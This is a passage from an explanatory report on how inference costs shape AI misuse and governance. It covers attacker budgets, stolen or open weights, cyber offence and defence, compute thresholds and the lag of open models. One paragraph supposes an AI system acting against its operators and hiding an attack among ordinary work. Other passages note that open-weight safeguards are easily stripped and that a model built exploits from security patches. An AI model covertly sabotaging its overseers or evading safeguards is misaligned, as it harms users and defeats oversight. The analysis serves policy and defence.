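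Malicious users can steal access by using someone else's account, in which case the victim pays until someone notices. They can also copy a closed model's parameters, which lets them escape the developer's controls, but they still have to find chips to run the model.

Once an open-weight model's parameters are public, people can run it without the developer's permission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can remove these models' safeguards much more easily than those of closed models, although many people lack the skill or the motive. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still refuse customers, so users need to own or rent chips to be fully independent.

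### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a user has $10,000 to spend on a hosted model that costs $4 per million output tokens. Moonshot AI charged slightly less, $3, for Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, according to Zhang. Ignoring the cost of input, the budget buys

$10,000 ÷ $4 × 1 million = 2.5 billion tokens.

That is enough for 2.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each or 125,000 answers of 20,000 tokens each. The table compares these with other tasks, using costs from the earlier sections.

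| Task | Cost of each | Number for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token answer at $4 per million tokens | 0.4 cents | 2.5 million |
| 20,000-token answer at $4 per million tokens | 8 cents | 125,000 |
| 20,000-token answer at GPT-6 Astra's $50 per million | $1 | 10,000 |
| Agent run in AISI's cyber tests | About $10 | About 1,000 |
| GPT-5 attempt at a two-hour software task | About $240 | About 40 |
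| o3 at its high-compute setting on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle | About $3,000 | 3 |

The agent runs are not directly comparable with the answers, because most of an agent's tokens are probably reread input, which is billed at a discount. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per run, 1,000 runs could process up to 50 billion tokens, 20 times as many as the same money would buy in output. Leaving out input also makes the short answers look cheaper than they are, since reading a long attached document can cost more than writing a brief reply.

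A hosting company has enough chips to produce 125,000 long answers quickly. A home computer that handles one request at a time, at Epoch AI's minimum speed of 35 tokens per second, would generate about 3 million tokens a day, or about 150 long answers. It would take more than two years to produce all 125,000.

Zhang sorts malicious actors into five tiers by how much money they can raise. At the same prices, their budgets would buy:

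| Tier | Budget | Output tokens at $4 per million | Agent runs at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | Under 250 million | Under 100 |
| Low | $1,000–$50,000 | 250 million–12.5 billion | 100–5,000 |
| Moderate | $50,000–$1 million | 12.5–250 billion | 5,000–100,000 |
| High | $1–10 million | 250 billion–2.5 trillion | 100,000–1 million |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Over 2.5 trillion | Over 1 million |

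Zhang based the tiers on what past attackers spent, drawing partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which fell in the two lowest tiers. Those sums had to cover everything an attacker needed, so the share available for computing would be smaller. But even $1,000 pays for 12,500 long answers, so money is hardly a barrier for someone who wants only written advice. He argues that evaluators should state what budget they assume, because earlier tests with small token budgets underestimated what an attacker could do with AI.

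### Why longer reasoning limits use at scale

In his October 2025 paper, published by the research centre GovAI, Ord considers a future in which pre-trained models stay at roughly GPT-5's level and most improvement comes from inference. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, a fixed stock of chips can handle only 1% as many tasks in the same time, or the same number 100 times more slowly. In the $10,000 example, the money would buy 25,000 answers of 100,000 tokens instead of 2.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens.

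A new model would then affect the world less when it first became available. The first systems to match human ability might cost more than human workers for a while. Ord sees a benefit in this, because safety researchers and policymakers could examine such systems before they spread.

He argues that costly inference also makes stolen parameters less valuable to anyone who wants to use them widely. In the earlier hypothetical case, training added half a cent to the cost of each answer, while producing the answer cost 1 cent without reasoning and 11 cents with it. A thief avoids the training cost, which is a third of the total without reasoning but only about 4% with it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level had been falling about fourfold a year, which reduces the saving further.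 By the same reasoning, open-weight models that need a lot of inference are less useful to people who download them, and less worrying.

This argument is about money, so it applies best to a company or government that wants to run a stolen model for millions of people. A malicious user may care more about avoiding supervision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once developers release a model's parameters, they can no longer see how people use it. Someone with harmful plans might pay 11 cents an answer for that privacy, even if a supervised service charged less.

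The framework partly supports Ord's point about cost. It attributes most of the risk from the largest open-weight models to well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting these models takes substantial compute and expertise.

### When a few answers are enough

Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few hard tasks done, such as someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, because they can spend their whole budget on those tasks. A budget of $10,000 split among ten tasks buys 250 million tokens for each, 12,500 times as many as in a 20,000-token answer. If performance keeps rising with inference, more models can reach a dangerous level, even though each model can do fewer tasks.

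The best support for this comes from AISI's cyber tests, in which success kept rising with the token budget. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. That price is too high for mass use, but a small criminal group could afford it. Finding unknown flaws would probably cost more, because the published fixes had already shown where these were.

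The exception is less convincing for biology and chemistry. Extra inference helps most with tasks whose results can be checked, and a model cannot test advice about laboratory work as easily as it can run a program. Zhang also cites research showing that weapons programmes depend heavily on tacit knowledge, practical skill acquired through experience, which additional tokens cannot directly replace. Cyber attacks therefore fit the exception better than Ord's own example does.

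Smaller models may also gain less than larger ones from additional tokens on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model improved about five times as much for each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test for these models, the smaller one improved more. He finds that larger models tend to benefit more on harder benchmarks, but the comparison covers only two models at three reasoning settings each.

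### Attackers who choose their targets

Defenders against cyber attacks may not be able to afford the same AI tools as attackers. Withers (2025), in the Center for a New American Security report *Tipping the Scales*, notes that most automated security software costs very little to run, so defenders can use it everywhere. If the best AI tools require expensive inference, defenders have to pay to run them on every system they protect, while attackers pay only for the systems they choose to target.

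Suppose a company uses 1,000 programs, 20 of which contain a serious flaw, and a thorough AI check costs $100 per program. With $10,000, the company can check 100 programs and would expect to fix two flaws, leaving 18. An attacker needs only one flaw, and one who spends the same amount checking 100 of the 1,000 programs at random would expect to find about 1.8.

The result changes if defenders share the cost. If 1,000 companies use the same 1,000 programs, they can check all of them for $100 per company, and every fix protects all the companies. Withers acknowledges that defenders can pool information and use widely available tools to fix flaws across many organisations. He also reports that the price of a given capability had fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a year later one company could check all 1,000 programs for $10,000, although attackers might by then have a newer model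 that finds flaws the older one missed.

He expects expensive inference to help mainly motivated, well-resourced attackers. He gives this possibility more space than the case for defenders, but says this is because the consequences would be serious, not necessarily because the evidence is stronger.

Large operations also take time. According to Withers, sophisticated attacks often require months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour. A simple model of how long AI agents would need is

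running time = hours of human work ÷ (number of agents × speed relative to a person).

An operation that takes people 10,000 hours would take ten agents 100 hours if each worked at ten times human speed. At GPT-5's rate of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, the operation would use 1 to 10 billion tokens, which would cost $4,000 to $40,000 at $4 per million. To finish in 100 hours, the agents would together have to generate about 2,800 to 28,000 tokens per second. The higher rate is about a quarter of the estimated output of a full GB200 rack with 25,000-token inputs.

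This calculation is very optimistic from the attacker's point of view. It assumes that agents work as well as skilled people, never fail and can divide the work perfectly. It also treats the number of agents and their speed as independent, although on fixed hardware increasing one reduces the other. In Dean's example, making each copy of a model 30 times faster reduced the total output of all copies by a factor of about 15.

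The model also applies to an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. If such a system must hide its attack among ordinary work and can spend only 1% of its actions on the attack, the 100 hours become 10,000, which is more than a year.

Estimating the harm would also require knowing how many people attempt such attacks, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. Cheap tokens could increase the number of attempts without making each one more likely to succeed.

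### Campaigns that small models can run

Some harmful uses need neither a large model nor long reasoning. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the compute needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He took the scale of each campaign from past cases, divided the campaign into text, image and audio tasks, and measured those tasks on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He then ran many simulations that varied uncertain inputs such as model size and message length.

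A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a chip for desktop computers, could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, had more capacity than the upper estimates required. Neither chip was subject to American export controls when he wrote.

Puri considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he acknowledges that their ability to carry out the campaigns successfully is not fully proven. However, he cites an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group. His simulations are good evidence that generating the material is cheap, but weaker evidence that the campaigns would work.

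Longer reasoning makes difficult tasks more expensive but barely raises the cost of easy, high-volume misuse. A short fraudulent message probably gains little from a long chain of thought, so the sender has no reason to pay for one. The argument that 100 times more inference per task means 1% as many tasks on the same compute therefore has little bearing on this kind of misuse.

### Rules based on training compute

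Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10^26. If users can improve a model's performance by using more compute for inference, a model below a threshold may perform like one above it.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. The Forethought version includes a rule of thumb for such comparisons:

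effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

For his example, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6×10^26 FLOP, which he rounds up to 10^27. By the same rule, only 100 times more inference would make the model equivalent to one trained with about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that offsetting each tenfold cut in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which is almost the same rate. But his estimate covers only one tenfold cut, and the example needs three. Scores also levelled off in every period he examined, so a user might stop gaining long before multiplying inference by 10,000.

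He concludes that thresholds are still useful but should allow for gains from inference. The limits may move, however, because newer models kept improving up to higher token counts than older ones on several benchmarks. The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is therefore speculative, but a smaller shift across a threshold is plausible.

Ord also wants to keep thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute. He suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. Regulators could also test what models can do with a large inference budget. He says the EU's law would let them rely on such tests, but SB 53 would not. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to take inference compute into account.

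Counting each user's inference towards a threshold would be harder, Forethought's paper explains, because regulators would have to judge how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it. Inference also does not need one large data centre, so Ord expects data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and chip export controls to become less effective.

Lowering the thresholds enough to cover small-scale misuse would restrict much ordinary work. Puri measured five legitimate uses of AI, including call-centre transcription and predicting protein structures. Each required more compute than any of the harmful campaigns he simulated.

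### How long the newest capability stays scarce

Barriers to a particular capability tend to fall over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders benefit from the same improvements, so they can stay ahead while others catch up with their earlier results.

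Their model covers the cost of training but not inference, and assumes people use only AI models they trained themselves. Open-weight models give users access sooner because they can download a model they could not afford to train.

A permanent lead does not prevent misuse if a dangerous task needs only a fixed level of ability, because others will eventually reach that level. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their advantage for defence, for example by running more or faster copies of their models to detect attacks. They caution that some capabilities may favour attackers even when the defender has a better model.

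Researchers have measured the delay in several ways:

| Comparison with leading closed models | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber ability (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
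| Models that fit on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The four-month estimate is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's earlier tests. Epoch AI's later estimate of 6 to 7 months uses different tests and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

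A model that is only months behind the best can still be much weaker. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's result. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, so a model that matched February's leaders could still be well behind these two.

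Benchmarks may also understate the delay. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. However, the measured gap was very small in at least one sensitive area. Zhang reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

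The estimate for gaming cards is the oldest in the table, and models have changed a lot since. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If that rate applied to much larger models, an ability that now needs 1 trillion parameters would need only 30 billion after about a year and a half. This extrapolation is rough because his data come from a leaderboard of open models with modest scores.

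A gaming card also generates tokens slowly. At 3 million tokens a day, a 50-million-token agent run could take more than two weeks, though it would be shorter if many of those tokens were earlier text, which the card reads faster than it writes new text. That delay may be acceptable to someone with one important task, but not to a company with thousands of customers.

The same spread of capability helps ordinary users, who get cheaper models and can keep private data on their own computers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models in AISI's tests are much cheaper to run than closed ones. It also reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap between open and closed models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

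### Subscriptions and quotas

Most ordinary users encounter these limits through a subscription. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Pro cost $20 a month and Claude Max cost $100, according to Zhang. At GPT-6 Astra's list price for programmers, $20 a month would buy 400,000 output tokens, enough for 20 answers of 20,000 tokens each. At $4 per million tokens, $20 would buy 250 such answers, or about eight a day.

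A subscription can include more than these amounts if the provider's costs are below list prices, or if many subscribers use little. But flat-fee providers still need usage limits, because a few people running agents all day could cost far more than they pay. Longer reasoning raises the bill for customers who pay by the token and makes subscribers with a compute limit reach it sooner. If the limit counts messages instead, the provider bears the extra cost and has a reason to give shorter answers.

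How much a user can run also depends on the time of day. A company needs enough chips for its busiest hours, which can leave many idle at night. Lower quotas at peak hours, which Anthropic has used, shift some demand to quieter times. These quotas affect people with fixed working hours more than people who can leave an agent running overnight.

Smaller models make ordinary use much cheaper. At $4 per million output tokens, $20 a month would pay for about 6,250 replies of 800 tokens (the OpenRouter average), or more than 200 a day, ignoring the cost of input. Someone who mainly wants summaries or help with emails may therefore never need an expensive plan.

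Before inference scaling, everyone could use an AI assistant of the same quality for about a dollar a day. The Forethought version of Ord's paper likens this to Andy Warhol's remark that rich and poor people drink the same Coca-Cola. With inference scaling, people who spend more can get better answers to the same question, and people with difficult problems have more reason to pay. Ord points out that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

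### The newest capability and last year's

By the rule of thumb for inference, ten times more inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or about a fivefold increase. A user who spends ten times as much on inference per question therefore gains roughly the equivalent of one year's growth in pre-training compute at the 2020–2024 rate. The advantage is probably worth less than a year of progress, because newer models also benefit from better algorithms, and it disappears on tasks where extra inference does not help.

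The newest models are also not always good enough to justify their price. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on its index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For work like this, people who can afford only last year's models may be at less of a disadvantage than one would expect from the benchmark scores.

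An ordinary user, such as a business that needs millions of answers, may have to wait until they are affordable. If the answers start out ten times too expensive, that takes 12 to 17 months at Denain's rates. A malicious user who wants a few harmful tasks done may already be able to pay, and mainly has to wait for a capable open-weight model, which can be run without a provider's permission. That takes about four to seven months on current estimates for cyber ability.
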